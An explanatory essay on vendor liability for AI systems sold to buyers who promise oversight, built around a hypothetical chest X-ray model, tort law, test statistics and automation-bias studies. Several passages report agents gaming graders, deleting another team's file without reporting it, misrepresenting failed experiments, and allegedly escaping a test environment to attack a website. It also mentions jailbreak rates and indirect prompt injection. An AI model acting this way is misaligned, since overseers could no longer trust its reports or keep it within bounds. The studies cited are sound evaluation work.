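# Vendor liability when buyers promise to take responsibility for unready AI

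## What a buyer's promise to take responsibility covers

Vendor liability for artificial intelligence is the legal responsibility of a company that develops an AI system (the vendor) for harm the system does after the company has sold or licensed it. The buyer is the organisation that acquires the system and uses it. Sometimes a vendor doubts that its system is reliable enough for the buyer's intended use, and the buyer promises that its staff will check the outputs, that it will obey the law, and that it will take responsibility for whatever goes wrong. Such promises, made to obtain the sale, are buyer assurances. Sellers of cars, drugs, machine tools and weapons received them long before anyone sold AI, and most of the law on their effect comes from those trades.

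In a hypothetical case, a vendor has built a model that reads chest X-rays and drafts reports. In the vendor's own tests, the model misses some early lung tumours that a radiologist would see. The vendor therefore considers it unready to work alone, meaning that nobody has shown it to be reliable enough for that use, though it may be for others. A hospital short of radiologists wants it anyway. Its managers write to the vendor that a radiologist will review every scan before a report goes out, that the hospital will use the model only as the law allows, that it will cover any claim, and that it "takes full responsibility" for the results. The vendor agrees to the sale. Some months later, the model drafts a normal report for a patient with an early tumour, the radiologist on duty approves it, and the cancer goes untreated for a year. The radiologist is the operator, the person meant to supervise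 the outputs. The patient is a third party who signed nothing and has never heard of the vendor.

Real products come close to this. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* describes First Read, a tool that drafts preliminary text for chest X-ray reports and leaves final approval to the radiologist. (The designation, from the US Food and Drug Administration, speeds a device's development but is not permission to sell it.) Other systems do narrower jobs with less human review. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports some breast-screening exams without a radiologist. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, this applies only to exams the system classes as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads every other exam, and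 a monitoring system sets the operating point at each site. Whether a system is "unready" therefore depends on the use, since the same system can be ready for easy scans but not for the rest.

The hospital's promise to keep a radiologist on every scan commits it to paying for radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, has said he is prepared to replace radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulations allow it (*CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, Radiology Business, 2026). A hospital under the same pressure to cut spending could sign its letter in good faith and regret it within a year or two.

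### Four things the hospital may have promised

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to show how loosely people use the word "responsible." Deborah Johnson retells it in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety (his role) and for the loss of the ship (he caused it). The doctors thought him responsible for his actions (he was sane), and a court held him responsible for the deaths (he was liable). Johnson adds a further sense, blameworthiness, which depends on the others. The hospital's letter is just as loose and contains at least four separate promises.

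A buyer who promises to supervise the model accepts a role. This promise can do the most for the patient, since a radiologist who catches the missed tumour prevents both the injury and any claim over it. Its value depends on the job the hospital gives the radiologist. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an assigned role should be clearly stated, fit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable role is the driver expected to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. "Review every scan" is unclear, because it could mean reading the image afresh before opening the draft, or glancing at the draft and clicking. The role may also conflict with the radiologist's other duties if there is a daily quota to meet. Supervision doesn't change the model, so any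 tumour that both the model and the radiologist miss (the residual error) still harms a patient.

A vendor may also want a radiologist in the arrangement for legal protection. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, distinguishes between people a system needs in order to function, people who are there to catch malfunctions, and people who serve as legal protection for the system's creator. One radiologist can serve all three purposes. Companies sued over their products have long pointed to human error, and Tschider argues that putting a human in the loop gives them more opportunity to do so. A vendor may therefore gain a defence from the promised review without any evidence that the review works.

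A promise of lawful use limits what the hospital may use the model for. For example, the hospital promises not to run the model on scans it has no right to process. If it breaks the promise, the vendor may be able to end the contract or sue. But the hospital already had to obey the law, and it can miss a tumour while obeying every rule, so this promise does almost nothing to address the vendor's actual worry. It matters more when the buyer's purpose is in question, as in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

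The promise to cover any claim is an indemnity, which means the hospital agrees to reimburse the vendor for what the vendor has to pay someone else. It takes effect after the harm and moves money between the two companies, so the patient can still sue the vendor. If the hospital is solvent and the wording covers the claim, the vendor may end up paying nothing, though caps and shares of fault can affect the amount. If the hospital has gone bankrupt by then, the vendor pays and has nobody to collect from.

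Finally, the hospital's managers can accept blame by saying publicly that the error was theirs. This may spare the vendor some bad press, but it is hard to see how it could do more. On Johnson's account, a person is typically blameworthy if they could understand and control their conduct, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. Whether the vendor meets those conditions depends on what it knew and did when it sold the model, and the managers' letter does not change that. The managers have also, in effect, assigned responsibility to a radiologist who signed nothing. Porter and colleagues intend their framework partly to expose arrangements like this, in which some people carry too much of the responsibility while others evade it.

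### Why the letter binds only the vendor and the hospital

The hospital's letter is part of the vendor's relationship with the hospital, which contract law governs. The vendor also has a legal relationship with people it injures, even if they never dealt with it, and this is governed by tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Regulation and criminal law govern its relationship with the state.

Lawyers call the bond between the parties to a contract privity. According to the entry on privity of contract from IRMI, an insurance reference publisher, a contract normally cannot give rights to or impose obligations on anyone who is not a party to it. A vendor and a hospital therefore cannot bargain away a patient's claim without her consent, just as two neighbours cannot agree between themselves to sell a third neighbour's car. The rule has exceptions. In English law, a 1999 statute lets some outsiders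 enforce a contract made for their benefit. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 in essence*, a summary for law students, also lists a few situations in which a contract may burden an outsider, such as an owner whose goods one keeper has passed on to another. None of these situations resembles that of a patient whose scan went through a model she did not know about.

Manufacturers once argued from privity that they owed care only to their immediate buyer. Writing for New York's highest court, Cardozo (1916) rejected that argument in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*. Buick had fitted a car with a defective wooden wheel bought from another firm and sold the car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. The wheel crumbled and MacPherson was hurt. Under Buick's argument, it owed care only to the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car. The court held that a manufacturer who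 knows that others will use a dangerous product must make it carefully, whatever its contract provides, because the duty has "its source in the law", as Cardozo put it.

The opinion offers the scan vendor a slightly better defense than that line suggests. Cardozo applied the duty to products that people would use "without new tests", and a vendor's lawyer could argue that a radiologist's review is a new test of every output. He also did not overrule an older New York case, *Loop v. Litchfield*, which is much like the hospital's. The maker of a small wheel for a circular saw had pointed out a defect to the buyer, who wanted something cheap and was ready to assume the risk. When the wheel later broke, the court held that the maker was not liable to the person leasing the machine. Cardozo explained that the danger was remote, since the wheel had lasted five years.

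His comparison with landlords is more useful for the hospital case. A landlord who lets a run-down house to a tenant bound to repair it is entitled to assume that the tenant will do so, and an injured guest must seek compensation from the tenant. But if the landlord lets a building for immediate use as a place of public entertainment, injury to outsiders is foreseeable and the landlord himself owes them a duty. The hospital case seems much closer to the second example, because a hospital buys a scan reader to use on other people. The vendor is also in a weaker position than Buick in one respect. Nobody claimed that Buick knew about the bad wheel, but the scan vendor had doubts, and the hospital's letter records that they discussed the model's limits.

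The state is not a party to the contract either. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), a grill operator named Eric Baker had agreed to take any employment dispute to private arbitration. The restaurant fired him soon after he had a seizure at work, and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued in its own name, seeking back pay and damages for him. The majority allowed the suit because "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". Three justices dissented, arguing that the agency should not be able to do for Baker what he had agreed not to do for himself. Even that argument would not help the scan vendor, since the patient agreed to nothing. The majority did accept that Baker's own conduct, such as taking a settlement, could reduce what the agency recovered. A settlement with the patient might therefore reduce what an agency could recover from the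 vendor, which the hospital's letter cannot do.

Medical-device rules work the same way. If the law requires a certificate before software may report scans unsupervised, the vendor needs that certificate even if a hospital offers to accept the consequences.

### What the patient would have to prove

To win a negligence claim under tort law, the patient would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty to take reasonable care, breached that duty, and thereby harmed her. The vendor might have breached it by selling the model while knowing that the promised review was a formality, but probably not if it had seen the review work well before the sale.

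Strict liability is liability that doesn't require proof of carelessness. Johnson's example is a company that must pay for a defect in its product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Johnson's definition also covers defendants with no causal connection to the event, which is too broad for products. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but non-statutory summary of American law, sellers are liable only for harm "caused by the defect".

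CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, notes that courts have widely adopted a division of product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a single corrupted copy of the model. The other two matter more here:

- **Design defect.** In the Restatement wording that an NYU Law course outline reproduces, a design is defective when "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. The patient might argue that the model should have withheld its draft until the radiologist had recorded a reading of the scan. If that was feasible and would have caught more tumours, the hospital's promise to supervise does not make the design any better. The word "reasonable" brings this test close to negligence, for all that lawyers file it under strict liability.
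- **Failure to warn.** A product can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate. The vendor told the hospital about the missed tumours. It told the patient nothing, and whether a warning to the hospital was enough is a separate legal question.

American courts have often hesitated to treat medical software as a product at all, so the patient might have to rely on negligence.

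Whichever claim she brings, she must prove that the vendor's conduct or product caused her injury. Porter and colleagues recommend a test under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Here the set includes the tumour, the model's draft reporting a normal scan and the radiologist's approval. If the radiologist would have acted on a draft that flagged the tumour, the model's miss was a necessary element of the set and therefore a cause, as was the radiologist's approval. The hospital's assurance doesn't change whether the miss was a cause under this test. Courts add further limits, for instance where a later act makes the first one too remote.

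### Two questions about the sale

Before signing, the vendor has to decide whether the hospital's promise moves legal liability away from the vendor, and whether the vendor's own doubts about the model should stop the sale regardless of that promise. These are separate questions, because a vendor that will not have to pay damages may still have reason not to sell.

Suppose a statute made hospitals alone liable for errors in diagnostic software, so that the vendor was no longer liable to patients. If a hospital's radiologists approved nearly every draft without looking closely at the image, tumours would still be missed at roughly the rate the model misses them when it works alone. The vendor had already judged that rate unacceptable, so its reason to refuse the sale would be as strong as it was before the statute.

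Now suppose there is no such statute and the hospital withdraws its offer to pay, but a trial on its own wards shows that radiologists miss fewer tumours with the model than without it. The vendor still has whatever liability the law imposes for the remaining errors. It can still reasonably sell the model if it has insurance and sets a price that reflects the risk, as carmakers do.

The answers partly depend on each other. In a negligence case, a judge or jury would want to know what the vendor believed about the radiologists' review when it sold the model, and a vendor that had never looked into the review would be harder to defend.

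## Judging whether the system is ready for the buyer's use

Whether a system is ready depends on its version, its use, the setting, and the failure rate people are willing to tolerate. The scan reader is ready for the hospital if there is good evidence that this version fails no more often than that rate when drafting reports on the hospital's scans.

A vendor can call its model unready for two reasons. It may have tested the model and found that it fails too often, so the vendor needs a better model or a narrower use. Or it may have tested too little to know whether the model is ready, and more testing could answer that. To find out which reason applies, the vendor has to define the harmful failure, decide how often that failure is tolerable, test on cases like the buyer's, and write down what the tests cannot show.

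The failure needs a more specific name than "errors". A draft report might misspell a drug, mistake an old scar for a tumour, or describe a scan with an early tumour as normal, and only the last made the vendor hesitate. The definition should be exact enough for two people to score the same case the same way. For example, a miss could be a draft that does not mention a tumour that is visible on the image and that doctors confirm within a year. The vendor should count false alarms separately, because a model that flagged every scan would never miss a tumour but would be useless.

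A vendor can start setting the tolerable miss rate by working out how many patients it would affect. If the hospital sees 200 early lung tumours a year, a 5% miss rate means ten patients and a 1% rate means two. A vendor can defend a rate above zero because radiologists also miss tumours, and in a hospital short of radiologists, some scans may wait weeks to be read. The vendor should fix the rate before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to settle for whatever the model achieved. These rates cover only the model's drafts, so a separate test is needed to measure how many of the misses a reviewing radiologist would catch.

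### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the vendor retrains its model and tests the new version on 60 scans with confirmed early tumours, none of which were used in training. The model flags all 60, but its true miss rate could still be above zero.

Call the true miss rate *p*. The chance that the model flags any one tumour is 1 − *p*, and if the cases are independent, the chance that it flags all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

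(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

In the hospital's case, if the model misses none of 60 tumours, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3/60, or about 5%. If the tolerable miss rate is 1%, the vendor needs about 300 tumours with no misses. The table shows the chance that a model with a given true miss rate would pass each test with no misses.

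| True miss rate | Chance of a clean run on 60 tumours | Chance of a clean run on 300 tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 5% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5% | Almost none |

A model that misses one tumour in fifty, twice the tolerable rate, would pass the smaller test nearly a third of the time. The bound means that a model with a miss rate of 5% or more would rarely do this well by luck, not that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 5%.

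Even one miss in 60 raises the upper bound to nearly 8%. If the vendor then retrains the model on the missed scan, the vendor needs fresh scans for the next test, because success on the old ones would show little about new patients.

The *n* in the formula counts tumours, not scans. If one scan in 200 shows an early tumour, the vendor would have to go through about 60,000 consecutive scans to find 300. It will probably assemble a test set from archives instead, but these are biased because the only tumours labelled in them are those that somebody found. The tumours every doctor overlooked are likely to be the hardest to detect, and they will be missing unless the vendor goes back to the earlier scans of patients who were diagnosed later. The test images may also not be independent. Sixty images of fifteen patients provide much less evidence than images of sixty patients, because a model that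 can detect a tumour in one image will probably detect it in another image of the same patient.

### Different scanners and deliberate attacks

The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the model misses 1% of tumours on images from fixed X-ray machines and 10% on images from portable bedside machines, where image quality tends to be lower. A vendor that tested only on fixed machines would measure about 1%. At a hospital where half the tumours appear on portable images, the real rate would be 5.5%. Testing another 3,000 tumours imaged on fixed machines would make the vendor more certain of the 1% figure but would not bring that figure closer to 5.5%.

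The vendor could instead run the model silently at the hospital for a few months, drafting reports that no one uses, and compare the drafts with the radiologists' findings and later diagnoses. The trial would need enough tumours from each type of machine, since 300 in total would leave only 150 for each and a bound of about 2%. Its results would also go out of date if the hospital bought new scanners or the vendor updated the model.

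Deliberate attacks are a deeper problem because they break the formula's assumption that failures turn up at a steady rate, as they would if patients arrived in no particular order. An attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail and reuses them. Attacks are more likely against an AI agent that reads email or handles payments than against a chest X-ray reader, which few people have a reason to fool.

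The security company Gray Swan publishes test results for leading models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works. Gray Swan reported that "no model came out clean" in its contest from March 2026, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models.

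In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) argued that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks do not adapt to the system under test. Zou co-founded Gray Swan, which sells evaluations and gains if people accept this argument, but it still seems right. For a use that attracts attackers, a vendor should report how much skilled effort it took to break the system, since the failure rate on ordinary cases is a poor measure of that.

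### How much reliability varies by model and task

A vendor might hope to skip some of this work by pointing to its model's general quality. Recent results give it little support.

In December 2026, Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they were supposed to respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

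Averaged over the scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a buyer who knows only that an agent runs on "Gemini 4" knows little about this risk.

The ranking of models changes with the task. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

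These figures are less precise than they look. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true rate could be below or well above the 2% that a buyer might tolerate. Repeating a scenario five times shows how consistently an agent behaves in that scenario, but doesn't test it in new kinds of situations. By the rule of three, an agent that never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to about 12% of similar ones. The scenarios are also not a random sample of any buyer's work, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them.

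Cheating also makes the tests that vendors use to judge readiness less reliable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation records and found agents that had obtained leaked solutions or gamed the grader. Passing a test this way is no evidence that the agent can do the job. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds, because its automated monitor can miss some cheating. The same correction applies to any failure count. If a grader detects only half of the failures, a clean run of 60 cases puts the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 10%, rather than the usual 5%.

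The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round from October 2026 in which six models each got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help. The researchers scored the results against a list of what they expect from human work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

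The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts a 65% result as a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as a key finding about what those models could do. An error like this is worse than an obviously broken result because a busy reader might believe it.

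In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested those two models and four others. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. A buyer therefore cannot take a top place on the index as evidence that a model is ready for work like Epoch's.

Epoch's results are a small sample from one employer, and we can't tell from a single attempt at each task how often a model would fail at it. But the results illustrate how much readiness depends on the use. The researchers dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. When they asked the same model to design a graphic in Epoch's style, the result was cluttered. Success "most of the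 time" is enough for a chart that a colleague can check at a glance, but not for a scan report.

### How test results become evidence of what the vendor knew

If the patient with the missed tumour sues, her lawyers will want the vendor's test results. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, except privileged ones such as confidential legal advice, and a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. In a negligence claim, the results help show what the vendor could foresee. They can also show what it should have warned about, and may support punitive damages if it hid a serious danger.

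The strength of a document as evidence depends largely on how closely it matches the sale. If an engineer wrote in an email that the system "misses small tumours behind the heart, do not use without a radiologist", that is strong evidence that the vendor knew of the weakness, but weaker evidence that it expected harm at a hospital that had promised a radiologist for every scan. The patient's lawyers would then ask who read the email and what they did about it.

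Many AI companies also publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and known limits. If the card lists the missed tumours, it proves that the vendor both knew about them and disclosed them. A vendor that omits them from its card when its internal results include them is in a much worse position than if it had no card.

American courts have tried to stop companies from avoiding liability by not testing their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. A vendor can therefore be liable for dangers it should have discovered. Vendors probably still have some incentive not to test, because it is harder for a patient to prove what a test would have shown than to produce its results. Public tests by outsiders reduce that incentive further.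 A company whose model cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs would struggle to persuade a jury that it had no reason to expect cheating.

Developers may also argue that no one could have foreseen how an autonomous system would behave. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine how the system works to find the human choices behind it, and treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the care its developer took. This would help most where a developer kept few records. The scan vendor, however, has a list of tumours its model missed, so it could hardly argue that another miss was unforeseeable.

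Regulators can challenge a vendor's claims about reliability before any patient proves an injury. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of seriously wrong invented statements) of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general's office said the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figures it used in marketing, and to tell customers about harmful uses it knew or reasonably should have known about. By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independently checked summaries without one severe hallucination to support its claim.

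A larger case began in November 2026, when the California Attorney General filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI. It concerns a July incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI was "well aware" that its models behave unpredictably, and that it missed or ignored signs of the escape while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state's evidence includes OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing.

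The state still has to prove these allegations, and they concern OpenAI's conduct of its own experiments rather than a sale to a buyer. But the same method of argument would work just as well against the scan vendor. A lawyer would ask the court to compare the vendor's public assurances with what its staff had recorded.

### Objections that better performance would not remove

Sometimes a vendor hesitates because it expects the system to work. Suppose a life insurer wants the scan reader to search applicants' old X-rays for early tumours and turn those people away. The vendor may warn that the model misses some tumours, but it probably objects to the use itself, because a perfect model would let the insurer reject more sick people.

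A vendor can tell whether it objects to the system's reliability or to the use itself by asking whether it would still refuse the sale if the system never failed. If it would, it objects to the use. Some proposed sales raise both objections. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, for example, Anthropic based its position on autonomous weapons largely on reliability but opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle.

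Tests can settle an objection about reliability, and a buyer can help by providing realistic cases or agreeing to a narrower use. These steps would not answer the objection to the insurer's plan, but a binding promise not to use the results against applicants might. If a vendor presents a moral objection as a technical one, the buyer may come back a year later with a good test result, and the vendor will have to either sell or admit that its stated reason was not the real one.

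The distinction is not completely clear, because the tolerable failure rate is partly a moral choice. Two people can agree that the scan reader misses 3% of early tumours and disagree about whether a hospital short of radiologists should accept that. But a good enough model would end their disagreement, whereas it would make the insurer's plan worse.

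## Testing whether the promised human oversight would catch the errors

The hospital promised a radiologist on every scan because the model misses tumours. The vendor can estimate what that promise is worth with one multiplication:

residual errors = cases × system error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose a hospital group puts 100,000 chest scans a year through the model, and 2,000 of them show something serious. If the model misses 5% of those 2,000, it drafts a normal report for 100 patients. Reviewers who catch 80% of these errors leave 20 patients with a wrong report, and reviewers who catch 40% leave 60.

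At 30 seconds a scan, 100,000 reviews take better and worse reviewers alike about 833 hours, or roughly half of one radiologist's working year. The better reviewers catch one miss for every ten hours of work, and the worse ones catch one for about every 21. Thirty seconds is realistic for breast screening, where *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports average reading times of 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without. If checking a chest X-ray against a written draft takes two minutes, the group needs 3,333 hours, or about two full-time radiologists. A vendor can ask to see the staffing plan. If it includes only a quarter of those hours, the radiologists will have to skim.

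The last term of the formula should be the share of scans the model got wrong that radiologists also miss when they have the model's draft in front of them. If radiologists miss 10% of serious findings when they read alone, using that rate leaves only 10 patients, but it assumes that radiologists and the model fail on unrelated scans. A faint tumour behind a rib is hard for both, and the radiologist sees it alongside a draft that calls the scan normal.

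### Experiments with wrong AI advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment.

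Those gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the experiment compared it with right advice and not with unaided readings, so part of the gap is the help that right advice gave. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of this research, adds that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than products in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it did not measure how often this happens in a working hospital.

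A later experiment is closer to the hospital's case because the errors came from a commercial product and included missed cancers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the English breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI support. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. If the hospital group's radiologists performed the same way, they would miss about 29 of the model's 100 missed cancers when reading unaided and about 61 when reading with the AI.

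The sample was small, with ten readers and 14 cancers. Readers also always used the AI on their second reading, though seeing the same cases again would more likely help them than hurt them.

With the AI's support, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. This may be because readers can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but a missing mark gives them nothing to inspect. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that vendors should tune their products to miss fewer cancers, even if that means more false alarms. They also warned against adding marks, since readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. If all the hospital group's scans had four or more marks, the extra nine seconds per scan would add up to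 250 hours a year.

Two recent randomised trials tested doctors reasoning from patient histories instead of images. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on how to use AI and judge its answers. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six cases. Use was optional, and about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed ones scored 73.3%.

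The errors affected only half of the cases, so if the doctors did equally well on the rest, the loss on the affected cases was about twice the average. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group. Sánchez points out that the trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect, but not whether training reduced it.

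In the second trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, chosen at random, the doctor saw suggestions from an AI assistant. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor did not see its suggestions. This let the researchers measure how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI when they haven't seen its suggestions.

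When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations and 38.8% of unassisted ones, after statistical adjustment. The difference could be due to chance (*P* = .09). If these figures are accurate, about two-thirds of the matches in assisted consultations came from cases that misled both the doctor and the assistant, and the rest came from seeing the advice. Hiding the model's draft from the radiologist would then fix only part of the problem. When a scan is hard for both to read, the patient needs a different test, such as a CT scan.

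Errors were far more frequent in all of these experiments than they would be in a hospital. The hospital group's model wrongly drafts a normal report for one scan in 1,000, so a radiologist who checks 50 drafts a day would see such an error about once every four working weeks. This lower rate could make the bias weaker or stronger than in the experiments. I expect it to be stronger, because a reader who has just approved several hundred correct drafts has little reason to doubt the next.

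### Trials in which doctors with AI did better

Some of the best evidence on AI in medicine is favourable. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Sensitivity was higher (80.5% against 73.8%) and the false-alarm rate was no worse. In the Spanish trial, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and the paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

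These results are compatible with radiologists being poor at catching the AI's errors, because MASAI measured the combined result and not how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught. Suppose the hospital group's model misses 100 of 2,000 findings, and its drafts cause radiologists to overlook 32 of those 100 that they would have caught alone, which is the drop that Taib and colleagues measured. The model's correct flags would then need to help radiologists find only 32 more of the other 1,900, or under 2%, for the total number of findings caught to stay the same.

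A vendor should therefore ask for both numbers. The combined result matters most if the alternative is a radiologist working alone, while the catch rate matters most if the vendor considers the model unready and is counting on the review to catch its errors.

Reviewers can also change correct outputs to wrong ones, and the formula leaves this out. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. If a model outperforms its reviewers on a task, the promised review could make the results worse.

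### What a reviewer needs and what the records show

A radiologist can catch the model's errors only under certain working conditions, and most of them leave traces in the hospital's records.

| What the reviewer needs | What the records tend to show without it |
|---|---|
| Time | Approvals within seconds of opening a draft, and faster ones when the queue is long |
| Independent information | Approvals before the radiologist has opened the image or the patient's earlier scans |
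| Competence | Low catch rates on test cases, or rates that fall over the years |
| Authority to overrule | Few overrides by junior staff, or managers who reverse them |
| Feedback | No link between approved reports and later diagnoses, and the same kind of miss recurring |

A reviewer's independence depends on when they see the AI's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a set of face-matching experiments in which performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing the AI's answer. The radiologist would therefore record a reading before opening the draft, but this would lose much of the time that a hospital short of radiologists hoped to save.

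The reviewer also needs something to check the output against. US regulators exempt some decision-support software from medical device rules if a clinician can independently review the basis for its advice, among other conditions. Xu (2026) argues in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that language models fail this condition because the reasons they print are just more output, not a record of how they reached the answer. The scan reader is easier to check in this respect because the radiologist has the image.

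Human reviewers may also lose skill as they get used to working with AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of cases before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in patients could explain the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital could keep its promise to have a qualified radiologist review every scan while its radiologists got worse at catching errors.

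Of these records, override rates are the easiest to collect and to misread. Xu imagines a clinic whose staff accept 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" assessments, and treats this as a sign that the chatbot works alone in practice, but good reviewers would also accept about 99% if the chatbot were right that often. In the hospital group, a perfect reviewer would correct a missed finding in 0.1% of drafts. Reviewers who catch 80% of the misses would make about seven such corrections a month, and those who catch 40% about three, a difference that chance alone could hide for months.

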